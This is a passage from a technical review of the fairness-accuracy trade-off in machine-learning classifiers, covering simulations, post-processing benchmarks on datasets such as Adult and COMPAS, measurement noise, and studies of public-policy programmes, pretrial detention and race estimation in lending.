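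Much of the apparent difference in accuracy disappears when the achieved disparities match. Hou and Zhang's classifier at α = 0.20 averages a disparity of 0.131 and an error rate of 25.3%, while the bias-score classifier at α = 0.14 averages 0.132 and 25.4%. Their excess risks still differ, at 3.6 and 1.9 points, because each is compared with the optimum at a different nominal tolerance.

The optimum accounts for an even larger share of the rise in error for the other two methods, at 4.6 of 5.1 points for the plug-in rule and 4.6 of 5.4 points for the bias scores.

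### A smaller sample and a wrong model

The paper's supplement has two more populations. In the second, the groups' positive cases are more alike, and Hou and Zhang halved the training and calibration samples to 500 each. The third has ten features with many extreme values, which the logistic regression behind the scores does not model correctly. The table gives the rise in error, in percentage points, as α goes from 0.20 to 0.08:

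| Population | Fair optimum | Hou and Zhang | Plug-in rule | Bias scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, blind | 4.6 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Second, blind | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Third, blind | 5.1 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| First, aware | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | – |
| Second, aware | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |
| Third, aware | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | – |

In the second population, the constraint does not bind the blind optimum until α falls below 0.14. Hou and Zhang's classifier loses accuracy sooner because its margin is now about 0.10. At α = 0.08, the margin is larger than the tolerance, so the formula would require the gap to reverse. The guarantee also fails, because the 95th percentile of the achieved disparity is 0.137. This agrees with their theory, which requires α to be at least twice the margin. Even in the first population, where that minimum is about 0.14, the two smallest tolerances are below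 it.

The third population is the better test of whether a small tolerance magnifies the effect of bad estimates. With the wrong model, the plug-in rule's excess risk is 2.8 points at α = 0.08, three times its value in the first population. But it is 3.1 points at α = 0.20, so the wrong model raises the whole curve without making it steeper. The bias scores' excess risk does grow, from 2.9 to 3.4 points, but much less than the optimum's error, which rises by 5.1 points.

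According to the worst-case theorems, errors in a blind classifier's group predictor can reduce accuracy far more at small tolerances. The results here show no such effect, but the smallest tolerance is 0.08 and each setting is a single population.

### Simulations that reach exact equality

Zeng and colleagues tightened the tolerance to α = 0 for aware classifiers under demographic parity. Their two groups are the same size, and each has two features spread evenly over a square. Label scores follow the same pattern in both groups, but every score is 0.2 higher in one. The unconstrained optimum has an approval gap of about 0.60 and an error rate of 36.4%.

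The second column below shows the optimum's error, calculated from the paper's formula. The third shows the fairness-aware excess risk of a classifier trained on 12,800 cases, averaged over 1,000 simulations.

| Tolerance α | Fair optimum's error | Fairness-aware excess risk (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 37.4% | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 38.2% | 0.3 |
| 0.10 | 39.0% | 0.2 |
| 0.00 | 40.0% | 0.2 |

In this population, the unavoidable loss accounts for the entire fall in accuracy, because the optimum's error rises by about 2.6 points while the excess risk falls by 0.3. The correction in the fairness-aware measure is small, at most about 0.1 points, because the achieved disparity stayed within about 0.01 of the tolerance and λ is at most 0.1.

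At exact equality, the excess risk fell from 4.1 points with 100 training cases to 1.0 with 800 and 0.2 with 12,800. With 100 cases, it was larger than the 3.6 points that the optimal classifier loses under exact equality.

*Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* also compares trained classifiers with a known optimum, using simulated curves in place of ordinary features. Like the optimum's error, the error of its aware classifier is flat where the constraint does not bind and rises as the tolerance tightens. The distance to the optimum shrinks steadily as the number of cases increases from 1,000 to 2,000 to 5,000.

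The paper's formula for the optimum lets us calculate the unavoidable loss. Under equal opportunity, the unconstrained gap in the main simulation is 0.20 and the error rate is 14.6%. Halving the gap raises the error rate to 15.0%, and closing it completely raises it to 16.3%. Closing the first half of the gap adds 0.35 percentage points of error, and closing the second half adds almost 1.4, four times as much. In Zeng and colleagues' population, closing the second half adds a little over twice as much error as closing the first.

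The functional paper also tests a version with a safety margin, which can make the curve look flatter near zero. The margin is about 0.077 for 1,000 cases but is capped at α. For every tolerance below 0.077, this version therefore aims for a measured gap of zero, and tightening α further changes nothing. A plot of its error against the nominal tolerance would show the loss leveling off where the optimum's curve is steepest. The versions with and without the margin have similar trade-offs when plotted against achieved disparity.

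### The same shape in regression

*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) studies models that predict a number, such as income, instead of making a yes-or-no decision. Its tolerance limits the distance between the two groups' distributions of predictions. The paper measures this distance by comparing the predictions for people in different groups who have the same rank within their own group.

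For two groups and squared error, the best adjustment keeps the weighted average of each pair and shrinks the difference between them. If D is the root-mean-square difference before the adjustment, and r₁ and r₂ are the groups' population shares, the formulas in the paper imply that

**added squared error = r₁r₂(D − α)²**

whenever α is below D. For two equally large groups whose predicted incomes differ by $8,000 at every rank, halving the difference adds 4 to the squared error (in thousands of dollars squared), and removing it adds 16. Half of the gap thus accounts for a quarter of the loss, as in the uniform-score example for classification.

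Wang and colleagues also consider limits on the average difference and on the largest difference. Under either limit, halving the gap causes at most a quarter of the loss from removing it completely. Halving the difference at every rank always meets the new limit and causes exactly a quarter of that loss, so the best adjustment cannot cause more. Suppose the difference is $4,000 at half of the ranks and $12,000 at the other half. Removing it completely adds 20 to the squared error. Halving the average difference adds 4 (20% of the full increase), and halving the largest difference adds 4.5 (22.5%).

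This result is only indirect evidence about classifiers, because a small change to anyone's prediction adds little squared error, while a classifier has to reverse whole decisions.

### Estimating the optimal curve on real data

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* shows how to estimate the fair optimum without knowing how the data were generated. The method needs only each person's group and soft label (the paper's name for the label score η). It does not need the features or train a classifier.

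Without a fairness constraint, the lowest possible error rate is the average, over all applicants, of the smaller of η and 1 − η. Computing it doesn't require observing any repayments.

With a constraint, the method takes a value of λ and estimates the groups' shares from one half of the data, which determsine the cut-off for each group. It then applies the cut-offs to the other half, adds up the expected errors and measures the gap. For equal opportunity, a group's true positive rate is the sum of η over its approved members divided by the sum over all its members. A search over λ then produces the curve, with more points close to exact equality.

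The paper tests the method on simulated normal data, on CIFAR-10H (images that many people have labelled) and on the Adult income data. Averaged over five runs, the estimated curve had a lower error than the fair classifiers trained with three existing methods, and it varied the least between runs. The distance between a trained classifier and the curve estimates the classifier's excess risk. Several classifiers were already above the curve at loose tolerances, where the constraint has no effect, so some of their excess risk is unrelated to fairness. The paper tentatively attributes this part to overfitting.

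A fourth method, MIFPO, fell below the estimated curve in almost every test of demographic parity, even though it used the same soft labels. If the curve were exactly the optimum, no real classifier could do that. The paper's explanation is that MIFPO solves a substitute problem whose answer is a lower bound on the achievable error, and that this bound varies a lot with the data. This is reasonable, but it means the comparison cannot confirm that the new curve is accurate.

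The accuracy of the estimated curve depends on the soft labels. The proofs assume that these are the true probabilities, but on Adult they come from a logistic regression. If that model is calibrated within each group but misses some information in the features, the curve is too high, and a better model could beat it. If the model is overconfident, the curve is too low. For people with a score of 0.9 but a true probability of 0.7, for example, the method estimates a 10% error rate when the actual rate is 30%.

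Averages of a few people's votes have a similar problem. Suppose an image is equally likely to get either label, and four people vote on it. The best guess is wrong half the time, but the estimated error rate averages only 31% because the votes are often lopsided by chance.

The proofs also assume that scores are spread smoothly, without many people sharing exactly the same one. The amount of data they require to estimate the cut-offs grows with the square of λ, so the steepest part of the curve needs the most data. In the uniform-score example, λ is five times as large at exact equality as at α = 0.20, so exact equality would require 25 times as much data. The guarantees hold for a λ chosen in advance, but the search picks values after looking at the data. Using a fixed grid of values would solve this.

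The method covers only aware classifiers. According to the paper, a group predictor could extend it to blind classifiers, but this would require more data. Errors in that predictor would affect the estimate of the optimum as well as the classifier.

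## Benchmark comparisons on real datasets

Benchmarks use real features, labels and group sizes rather than simulated ones, but they can only measure how accurate trained classifiers are and how large a gap they leave between groups. The observation that accuracy drops faster near exact equality between groups comes from these benchmarks.

### Xian and Zhao's experiments

Xian and Zhao tested their post-processing method, LinearPost, on five tasks, using 30% of each dataset for testing:

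| Task | Prediction | Groups | Examples | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 48,842 | 14,700 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Black and white defendants | 5,278 | 1,600 |
| ACSIncome, two classes | Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 1,664,500 | 499,000 |
| ACSIncome, five classes | Income bracket | Five racial groups | 1,664,500 | 499,000 |
| BiasBios | One of 28 occupations, from a biography | Two sexes | 393,423 | 118,000 |

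All the classifiers in the main comparison were blind. Two of the four methods compared with LinearPost also use post-processing. They are the bias scores of Chen and colleagues and FairProjection, which changes a model's scores as little as possible to make them fair. The other two methods impose the constraint during training. Reductions trains many classifiers with different penalties for each kind of mistake and picks one at random for each decision. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict people's groups from the first network's internal features, and the first is trained to prevent this. The base models ranged from logistic regression to BERT, a language model used for the biographies. Each result is an average over five random seeds.

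LinearPost usually had the best trade-off among the post-processing methods, especially with more than two classes. The bias-score method sometimes reached smaller fairness gaps but took far longer to compute. The in-training methods could be more accurate at loose tolerances, but they usually did not reach gaps as small as those from post-processing.

As Xian and Zhao tightened the tolerance, accuracy fell faster and the gap on test data eventually stopped shrinking. They do not say at what tolerance either change begins. They blame the overfitting and the group-predictor errors discussed earlier, and add in brackets that the drop "may simply be due to the inherent tradeoffs". The experiments do not show how much each contributes.

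The BiasBios results need separate treatment because Xian and Zhao plot the root mean square of the gaps across occupations, while α limits the largest gap. If the gap between men and women were 0.20 in one occupation and zero in the other 27, the plotted figure would be 0.04.

### Calibrated and attribute-aware predictors

Two further comparisons give more direct evidence about the causes. In one, Xian and Zhao post-processed the same blind predictors with and without calibration. Both versions use the same population and features, so they have the same fair optimum. Any difference in accuracy at the same achieved disparity must therefore be a difference in excess risk.

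Calibration led to smaller gaps, better accuracy or both in many cases, but not consistently across datasets, models and criteria. These results support the claim that errors in the predictors contribute to the accuracy loss, but they do not show that those errors make the loss accelerate as the tolerance nears zero. Some of the gains may come from extra information, because calibration used the post-processing data's true labels and groups, which LinearPost otherwise ignores.

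The inconsistency is unsurprising. The guarantee described earlier requires the predicted probabilities for every combination of group and label to be jointly correct. Xian and Zhao used standard calibration methods (Platt scaling on the two small datasets and isotonic regression on the others), which adjust one class at a time and do not ensure this. They also calibrated and post-processed on the same data, although they say separate data would be better.

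Xian and Zhao also compared aware and blind predictors, both uncalibrated. Before post-processing, the aware predictors were generally more accurate but had larger gaps. Afterwards, they reached smaller gaps than the blind ones in most cases, which Xian and Zhao attribute to better group predictions. But knowing the group also improves the fair optimum, so this comparison cannot separate the two parts of the loss.

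### A nearly flat curve on Adult

Hou and Zhang also used Adult, with equal opportunity between men and women, and found almost no loss. They trained on 16,000 people, calibrated on another 16,000 and tested on the remaining 16,842, repeating this 100 times. The blind results for their method and for the plug-in rule of Zeng and colleagues, which has no safety margin, were:

| Tolerance α | Error, Hou and Zhang | Average gap | 95th percentile of gap | Error, plug-in rule | Average gap |
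|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 15.0% | 0.069 | 0.120 | 15.0% | 0.094 |
| 0.08 | 15.0% | 0.052 | 0.109 | 14.9% | 0.089 |
| 0.06 | 15.0% | 0.037 | 0.077 | 15.0% | 0.085 |
| 0.04 | 15.1% | 0.028 | 0.059 | 15.0% | 0.066 |

The aware results are almost identical. Bias scores also had an error of 15.0% at three of the four tolerances. The paper gives 15.7% at the fourth, α = 0.06, which is probably a misprint, since the error is 15.0% again at the tighter α = 0.04.

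These results are compatible with a rapid drop elsewhere, partly because the constraint has little to correct here. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of in-training methods, found an average equal-opportunity gap of 0.079 between the sexes for ordinary neural networks on Adult. A tolerance of 0.10 would therefore often require no change.

Closing the gap also affects few people. Only about 1,770 people in Adult, or 3.6% of the dataset, are women who earn more than $50,000. To raise their true positive rate by 0.08, a classifier has to correctly classify more of them, equal to about 0.3% of the dataset. If the women newly classified as high earners have an average score of 0.4, this changes 0.7% of all decisions and raises the error rate by about 0.14 percentage points.

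Demographic parity is a much larger demand on the same data. Han and colleagues found a gap of 0.167 in the rate of positive decisions. Women make up about a third of the dataset, so closing that gap requires changing at least 5% of all decisions. Xian and Zhao tested demographic parity and equalized odds as well as equal opportunity, and they used smaller tolerances than 0.04. (They timed their method at α = 0.001.)

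Hou and Zhang's safety margin brought their classifier close to exact equality anyway, so the range of α explains less than it seems to. With about 3,800 high earners in the calibration set, the margin is 0.028, so at α = 0.04 the target for the measured gap was only 0.012. For an aware classifier on Adult, the slope of the fair optimum's curve under equal opportunity cannot exceed 0.20, the share of the population who are high-earning men. Closing the last 0.012 would therefore raise the optimum's error by at most 0.24 percentage points. If a classifier's accuracy on this task dropped by several percentage points as the tolerance approached zero, nearly all of the drop would be avoidable.

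### Comparing methods at the same disparity

Many papers have introduced training methods that supposedly improve on post-processing. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested that claim with 11,000 models. Five of their six datasets come from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, and have between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows. The sixth is the smaller Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS). They used equalized odds between racial groups as the fairness criterion. On each dataset, they combined four kinds of base model with five fairness methods and trained 50 versions of each combination.

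Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons had two flaws. Researchers compared post-processing at exact equality with rivals that had only reached approximate equality. They also compared methods built on base models of different quality, so a better base model could look like a better fairness method. To correct the second flaw, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" each fair model by keeping its scores, dropping the constraint and choosing the most accurate cut-off for each group. This measures how accurate the underlying scores are.

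They then chose the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data and post-processed it at tolerances spaced 0.01 apart. On test data, the resulting curve matched or beat every other model on every dataset, within 95% confidence intervals. The intervals were wide on MEPS, so the evidence there is weaker.

This result lets us put a lower limit on some methods' excess risk. One method, which learns a new representation of the data with less group information, achieved small gaps but at what Cruz and Hardt call "a steep accuracy cost". Post-processing was more accurate at the same disparity, so the fair optimum must be at least as accurate as post-processing, apart from sampling error. The accuracy difference between the two methods is therefore avoidable. The post-processed model's own accuracy loss could still come from the fairness constraint or from excess risk.

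The result covers only aware classifiers, since post-processing with a separate cut-off for each group requires knowing everyone's group. This may partly explain why Xian and Zhao, who tested blind classifiers, found that in-training methods were sometimes more accurate. Their data split could also have contributed. On Adult and COMPAS, the in-training methods learned from 70% of the data, while the base models for post-processing learned from only 35% because the other 35% was used for the post-processing step.

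Cruz and Hardt also illustrate why equalized odds can reduce accuracy especially sharply when it must hold exactly. For each group, the possible cut-offs trace out a curve of true positive rates against false positive rates. Exact equality requires every group to have the same pair of rates, and that pair must be achievable for the group whose labels are hardest to predict. The classifier may then have to make some decisions at random in the other groups, even though their scores would support more accurate ones. In their example, with a tolerance of 0.05, each group can return to its own curve and no random decisions are needed. For the given scores, the loss from randomizing is unavoidable at exact equality.

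The most accurate model's equalized-odds gap also depends on the number of groups. On the income task, the gap was 0.38 with four racial groups and 0.16 with two. On two of the five census tasks, the gap with two groups was already below 0.01, so a tolerance of 0.01 would not reduce accuracy.

### Recent benchmarks

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) evaluates Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a widely used post-processing tool that sets cut-offs for each group to equalise the chosen rates. The eight evaluations include lending, health care and education. The tool reduced disparity in 9 of the 14 combinations of dataset and model where the original demographic-parity gap exceeded 0.2, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where the gap was below 0.05.

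Four cases are too few to establish a rate, but sampling error would produce this pattern. When the original gap is smaller than the error in the new cut-offs, a correction is about as likely to add disparity as to remove it. All five failures at large gaps became improvements when Narla either excluded very small groups or fitted the cut-offs on held-out data instead of the training data. The COMPAS dataset has six racial groups in this study, and the smallest contains 11 people.

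Narla also measures the loss of accuracy in some evaluations, but those figures do not isolate the effect of the fairness constraint, because ThresholdOptimizer maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. If 24% of people have positive labels, the best cut-off for balanced accuracy is 0.24 instead of 0.5. Moving to that cut-off lowers ordinary accuracy even without a fairness constraint.

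*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), by contrast, reports a nearly straight trade-off between accuracy and unfairness. A tabular foundation model is a network trained on many tables that can then classify people in a new one. The paper plots the best combinations of accuracy and unfairness from several stages of training, using versions trained with four different penalties on unfairness. Convexity allows a straight line, so the result is consistent with the theory, but it shows that the accuracy loss does not always visibly accelerate. Four penalties may be too few, though, to show a bend near zero unfairness.

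Zhang and colleagues compared their method with seven others, including LinearPost, on Adult and three tasks with four or more classes. They judged in-training and post-processing methods separately because each type's effectiveness varied between datasets, and they found their method competitive in both comparisons. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares interventions before, during and after training on synthetic data generated with privacy protection. Its accuracy curves include the effects of both the synthetic data and the fairness constraint.

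### Why training under a constraint can stall

An in-training method has to learn the scores and satisfy the constraint at the same time. The gap between groups depends on yes-or-no decisions, which jump when a score crosses the cut-off, so gradient-based training cannot minimise it directly. Some methods therefore penalise a smooth substitute, such as the difference in average scores. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.55, while half of group B score 0.90 and half score 0.20. The average is 0.55 in both groups, so the penalty is zero, but a cut-off of 0.5 approves all of A and only half of B.

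Reductions has to train a long series of classifiers, which Xian and Zhao stopped after 50. The final mixture may not reach the tolerance if the series is too short or the individual classifiers are poor. Adversarial training can be unstable because its two networks work against each other. Han and colleagues saw this in their benchmark of 45,079 training runs. For most methods, a stronger penalty gave a smaller gap between groups, but the results of adversarial training were scattered, with no clear trade-off. On tabular and image data, the gap also varied more during training than accuracy did.

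Post-processing avoids most of this because the scores are already fixed. LinearPost chooses its weights by solving a linear program, which software can solve exactly. At α = 0.001, this took less than a second on Adult but 47 minutes for equalized odds on BiasBios.

Cruz and Hardt's results suggest that in-training methods stall because of their final decisions, not their scores. After unprocessing, the fair models had about the same accuracy and gaps between groups as ordinary models. Post-processing ordinary models produced the small gaps that only the fair models had before. A developer whose in-training method stops at a gap of 0.05 may therefore be able to reach a smaller one by post-processing its scores, if the classifier can use people's group membership.

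### Noise in a measured gap

Suppose a classifier finds exactly 60% of high earners of each sex in Adult. Hou and Zhang's test sets contain about 610 high-earning women and 3,420 high-earning men. The standard error of the measured gap is

**√(0.6 × 0.4/610 + 0.6 × 0.4/3,420) ≈ 0.022**

which is more than twice a tolerance of 0.01. The 95% margin of error is 0.042. To reduce it to 0.01, the test set would need about 11,000 high-earning women, six times as many as the whole dataset contains.

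This noise accounts for most of the gap that Hou and Zhang report at α = 0.04. Their calibration set is nearly as large as the test set and adds about as much error, so the combined standard error is 0.031. With a target gap of 0.012, that much noise produces an average measured gap of about 0.027 in absolute value between the sexes, close to the 0.028 they report.

The standard deviations in Han and colleagues' benchmark are of similar size. They trained ordinary networks on ten random splits of each dataset, with these results (in percentage points):

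| Dataset and groups | Accuracy | Demographic-parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 7.9 ± 2.9 |
| Adult, race | 85.2 ± 0.3 | 12.2 ± 0.7 | 8.8 ± 2.9 |
| COMPAS, sex | 67.1 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 2.5 | 11.5 ± 4.7 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.1 ± 1.1 | 16.8 ± 3.5 | 20.1 ± 4.0 |
| German Credit, sex | 75.4 ± 2.0 | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 2.7 ± 1.8 |
| ACSIncome, sex | 82.3 ± 0.1 | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 1.8 ± 0.4 |
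| ACSIncome, race | 82.4 ± 0.1 | 9.8 ± 0.4 | 6.2 ± 0.5 |

Equal-opportunity gaps on Adult vary by almost three points from split to split, while accuracy varies by about a third of a point. Only the ACSIncome results are precise enough to distinguish a gap of 0.01 from zero with any confidence. Even a large test set can contain too few members of a small group to estimate its gap that precisely. If a group makes up 2% of 320,000 test cases and a quarter of its members have positive labels, its true positive rate still has a standard error of about 0.012.

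Noise can also make accuracy appear to fall faster near zero when it does not. Benchmarks usually average the size of the gap over several runs, whichever group is ahead. On a test set as small as Xian and Zhao's for COMPAS, the standard error under demographic parity is about 0.025 if the classifier makes positive predictions for half of each group. A perfectly fair classifier would then show an average gap of 0.020. The table applies that amount of noise to the uniform-score example from the section on perfect knowledge:

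| True gap | Error rate | Average measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29.20% | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 29.55% | 0.050 |
| 0.02 | 29.81% | 0.026 |
| 0.01 | 29.90% | 0.022 |
| 0.00 | 30.00% | 0.020 |

As the true gap shrinks from 0.02 to zero, the error rate rises by about 0.1 points for each 0.01 decrease in the gap. Plotted against the measured gap, it rises by about 0.3 points for each 0.01 decrease, so the last part of the curve looks three times as steep as it is. This could contribute to what Xian and Zhao observed, since the curve takes this shape when the measured gap stops shrinking while accuracy keeps falling. The distortion is greater with more groups, because the largest difference among several noisy rates tends to be larger than the difference between two. For four groups of equal size, the average measured gap when the true gap is zero would be almost twice as large as for two groups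 of that size.

Choosing the best models by their test results creates the opposite error. Suppose a researcher trains 50 models that all have a true gap of 0.03, and each measured gap has an independent standard error of 0.02. The chance that at least one measured gap falls below 0.005 is then 97%. Errors on a shared test set are correlated, so the real chance is lower, but plotting only the best combinations of accuracy and disparity would still make near-equality seem to sacrifice less accuracy than it does. Cruz and Hardt avoided this bias for their post-processing curve by selecting the model and its cut-offs on validation data. Xian and Zhao avoided it by averaging the results at each tolerance over all five seeds.

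### A narrow set of datasets

Xian and Zhao, Hou and Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Han and colleagues all used Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, so agreement among their results partly reflects that one dataset. Even so, their figures may not be comparable. Han and colleagues found that the accuracies on Adult in earlier papers differed by up to 17 percentage points, partly because researchers prepared and split the data differently. Differences that large would hide the tenth of a point that Hou and Zhang's classifier loses between α = 0.10 and α = 0.04.

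Cruz and Hardt excluded two other popular datasets, COMPAS and German Credit. They excluded COMPAS because earlier work had found biased measurements and features that reveal the label. German Credit has only 1,000 people, dates from 1973 to 1975 and does not record sex accurately. Han and colleagues also consider German Credit unsuitable, because its gaps vary so much between splits, but they recommend COMPAS because its gaps are consistently large. A dataset can have consistently large gaps and still have labels that do not measure what a court needs to predict. The accuracy lost on such a dataset is weak evidence of the loss in real decisions.

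## Studies of real decisions in public policy, justice and lending

Many public agencies use a model to choose a fixed number of people for help, and do not need to classify everyone else correctly. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) reports almost no loss of accuracy from equalising groups in four such problems. A study of pretrial detention found a larger loss, partly because it measured a different quantity.

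### Four public-policy problems

Three of the problems came from projects with government agencies. The fourth uses public data from DonorsChoose, a charity that helps teachers raise money for classroom supplies.

| Problem | Predicted outcome | Places | Base rate | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Neighbourhood income |
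| Student support, El Salvador | Not returning to school | 10,000 | 25% | Age relative to grade |
| Classroom crowdfunding, United States | Project not fully funded | 1,000 | 24% | School poverty |

Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that had the predicted outcome. Their fairness criterion was equal opportunity, which here means that groups have equal recall, the share of people in need whom a programme reaches. They compared groups by the ratio of their recalls rather than the difference.

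For each problem, they trained many models on past data and worked out how many places each group needed in one cohort for recall to be equal across groups. They then gave each group that many places in the next cohort, and repeated the test over 5 to 10 cohorts.

Before the adjustment, recall in the jail project was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, and in El Salvador the disparity reached 250%. The adjustment brought the jail project's recall ratio close to one and substantially narrowed the gaps in the other projects. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any project, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With so few cohorts, however, a loss of a fraction of a point could easily go undetected.

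In the jail project, equal recall was harder to reach for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort. Their recall relative to white people's varied more over time, especially when Rodolfa and colleagues picked a separate best model for each group. The researchers suspect that this method overfits small groups, and it did better when they resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20%. They also tried a model trained under a fairness constraint, but selecting its 500 highest scores was no fairer than using an ordinary model, because a constraint met at one cut-off need not hold at another.

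Rodolfa and colleagues aimed for exact equality in these tests, where theory predicts the steepest fall in accuracy. The coin argument for convexity still works with a fixed number of places, since a random choice between two lists of 500 people is always a list of 500. But they did not test the tolerances in between, so their results do not show whether the small loss accelerates. The results also do not separate the accuracy lost to the constraint from excess risk. If a model's scores were too low for one group, equalising recall might correct that error and hide part of the loss.

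### Pretrial detention in Broward County

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) studied decisions about whom to hold in jail before trial. The study used records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, from the COMPAS data that the news organisation ProPublica compiled. Its model predicted arrest for a violent crime within two years and did not use race.

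A rule that detains the riskiest 30% of defendants would hold 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it would hold 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues looked for race-specific cut-offs that met each fairness criterion exactly, still detained 30%, and prevented as much violent crime as possible. The table shows averages over 100 random splits of the data. "Low risk" means the unconstrained rule would have released the person.

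| Criterion | Detainees who are low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The rise is relative to the crime that released defendants would commit under the unconstrained rule. The data exclude people who were free for too little of the two years to show whether they would reoffend, unless police arrested them for a violent crime, so the figures may be wrong for the full range of defendants a judge sees. Like the policy study, this one tested only exact equality, so it measures the total loss but not how the loss grows as the tolerance tightens.

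### Why the losses look so different

Both studies fixed the number of people selected and used a separate cut-off for each group. These choices may explain why their results differ from benchmark results for blind classifiers, but not why the two studies' results differ from each other. Both also started with large disparities, so exact equality required real changes.

Part of the contrast comes from the units. Suppose the unconstrained rule releases 700 of every 1,000 Broward defendants, and 100 of those released (an assumed figure) commit a violent crime. A 9% rise would then mean nine more crimes. Because the number of detainees is fixed, nine more people would also be detained unnecessarily, making 18 more errors in total.

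For comparison, El Salvador's programme selected 10,000 of about 300,000 students, with a precision of roughly 50%. If precision fell by one percentage point, the programme would miss 100 more of the students who drop out.

| Measure of loss | Broward, demographic parity | El Salvador, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Share selected | 30% | 3% |
| Fall in precision | 3 points | At most 1 point |
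| Rise in overall error rate | 1.8 points | At most 0.07 points |
| Rise in missed cases | 9% | At most 0.14% |

The loss in Broward is at least three times as large as in El Salvador when measured by precision, but over 60 times as large when measured by missed cases. El Salvador's programme reaches only about 7% of future dropouts, so even a noticeable change in its list hardly affects the number of dropouts it misses.

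Because recall is low, the gap between groups can also be large as a ratio but small as a difference. If each group had the same number of future dropouts and one group's recall were 2.5 times the other's, the recalls would be about 4% and 10%. The difference would be about 6 percentage points, so a tolerance of α = 0.10 on the difference would not require any change.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss stays small because few people can be selected. A short list contains only people with high scores, and people just below the cut-off are nearly as likely to need help as those just above it. Replacing some of those above with people from another group just below therefore loses few true positives. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, tested this idea on six academic datasets and found that it held when the base rate was much higher than the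 share selected and the model was good enough. But on four of the datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, the loss of precision was largest when few people were selected.

The loss also depends on the fairness criterion. Goethals and colleagues found that, averaged over selection rates from 1% to 100%, demographic parity lowered precision by 2.6 points on COMPAS and 2.5 on Adult, while equal opportunity lowered it by 1.4 and 0.9. This ordering can reverse, however. When they added noise to the disadvantaged group's features, the loss under equal opportunity rose faster, because the other group's recall had to fall to match. Corbett-Davies and colleagues did not test equal opportunity, and Rodolfa and colleagues did not test demographic parity.

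*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) proves that when places are scarce, the loss of utility under some fairness definitions can be unbounded. It also proposes a variant of equal opportunity for which the loss is bounded.

### A dispute over the labels

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that a fall in measured accuracy does not necessarily reduce public safety. COMPAS data record arrests, and police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct. They cite figures in which Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but 12.5% of illegal drug users. A model that departs from these biased labels may look less accurate while predicting actual crime better.

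Their own experiment does not show such an improvement. They trained a series of models on COMPAS data and compared the most accurate one with one close to demographic parity. Accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for others, although this seems to measure agreement with COMPAS's own risk categories. When they checked both models' predictions against records of who reoffended, the most accurate model made 321 errors and the one close to parity made 424. The paper uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative" inconsistently, but this does not affect the totals.

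Corbett-Davies and colleagues anticipated the objection that arrest records are biased, so they predicted only violent crime, for which they considered the records less biased. They cite evidence that the racial make-up of people arrested for violence matches victims' reports. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, however, cite studies that control for neighbourhood conditions and find no higher rate of violent crime among Black people. The Broward data cannot resolve the disagreement, because they include only crimes that led to an arrest. If the arrest records are biased, the true rise in violent crime could be well below 9%, but no one has measured it.

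### Guessing race from names and addresses

US lenders often have no record of an applicant's race, so they test their models with an imperfect prediction of it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) describes. BISG multiplies the surname's frequency within each racial group by that group's share of the neighbourhood, then rescales the results to add up to one.

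Suppose that 2 in 1,000 Black people and 1 in 1,000 white people have a certain surname, and that a neighbourhood is 30% Black and 70% white. Multiplying each group's surname rate by its share of the neighbourhood gives 0.6 and 0.7 per 1,000, so an applicant with that name and address has a 46% chance of being Black. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames do not vary with location. It also relies on census data, which undercount minorities and omit many of their rarer surnames.

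BISG assigns the wrong group to 15.1% of voters in Florida, according to *STRATA* (2025). Random errors at that rate would shrink a measured gap between two equally sized groups to about 70% of the true gap. But the errors are not random. BISG often classifies members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white, and these applicants may also be more likely to get loans.

Analysts can count each applicant fractionally, using the estimated probabilities, but this can also hide a gap. In the extreme case, the uninformative predictor described earlier gives everyone a probability of 0.5, which makes every gap appear to be zero.

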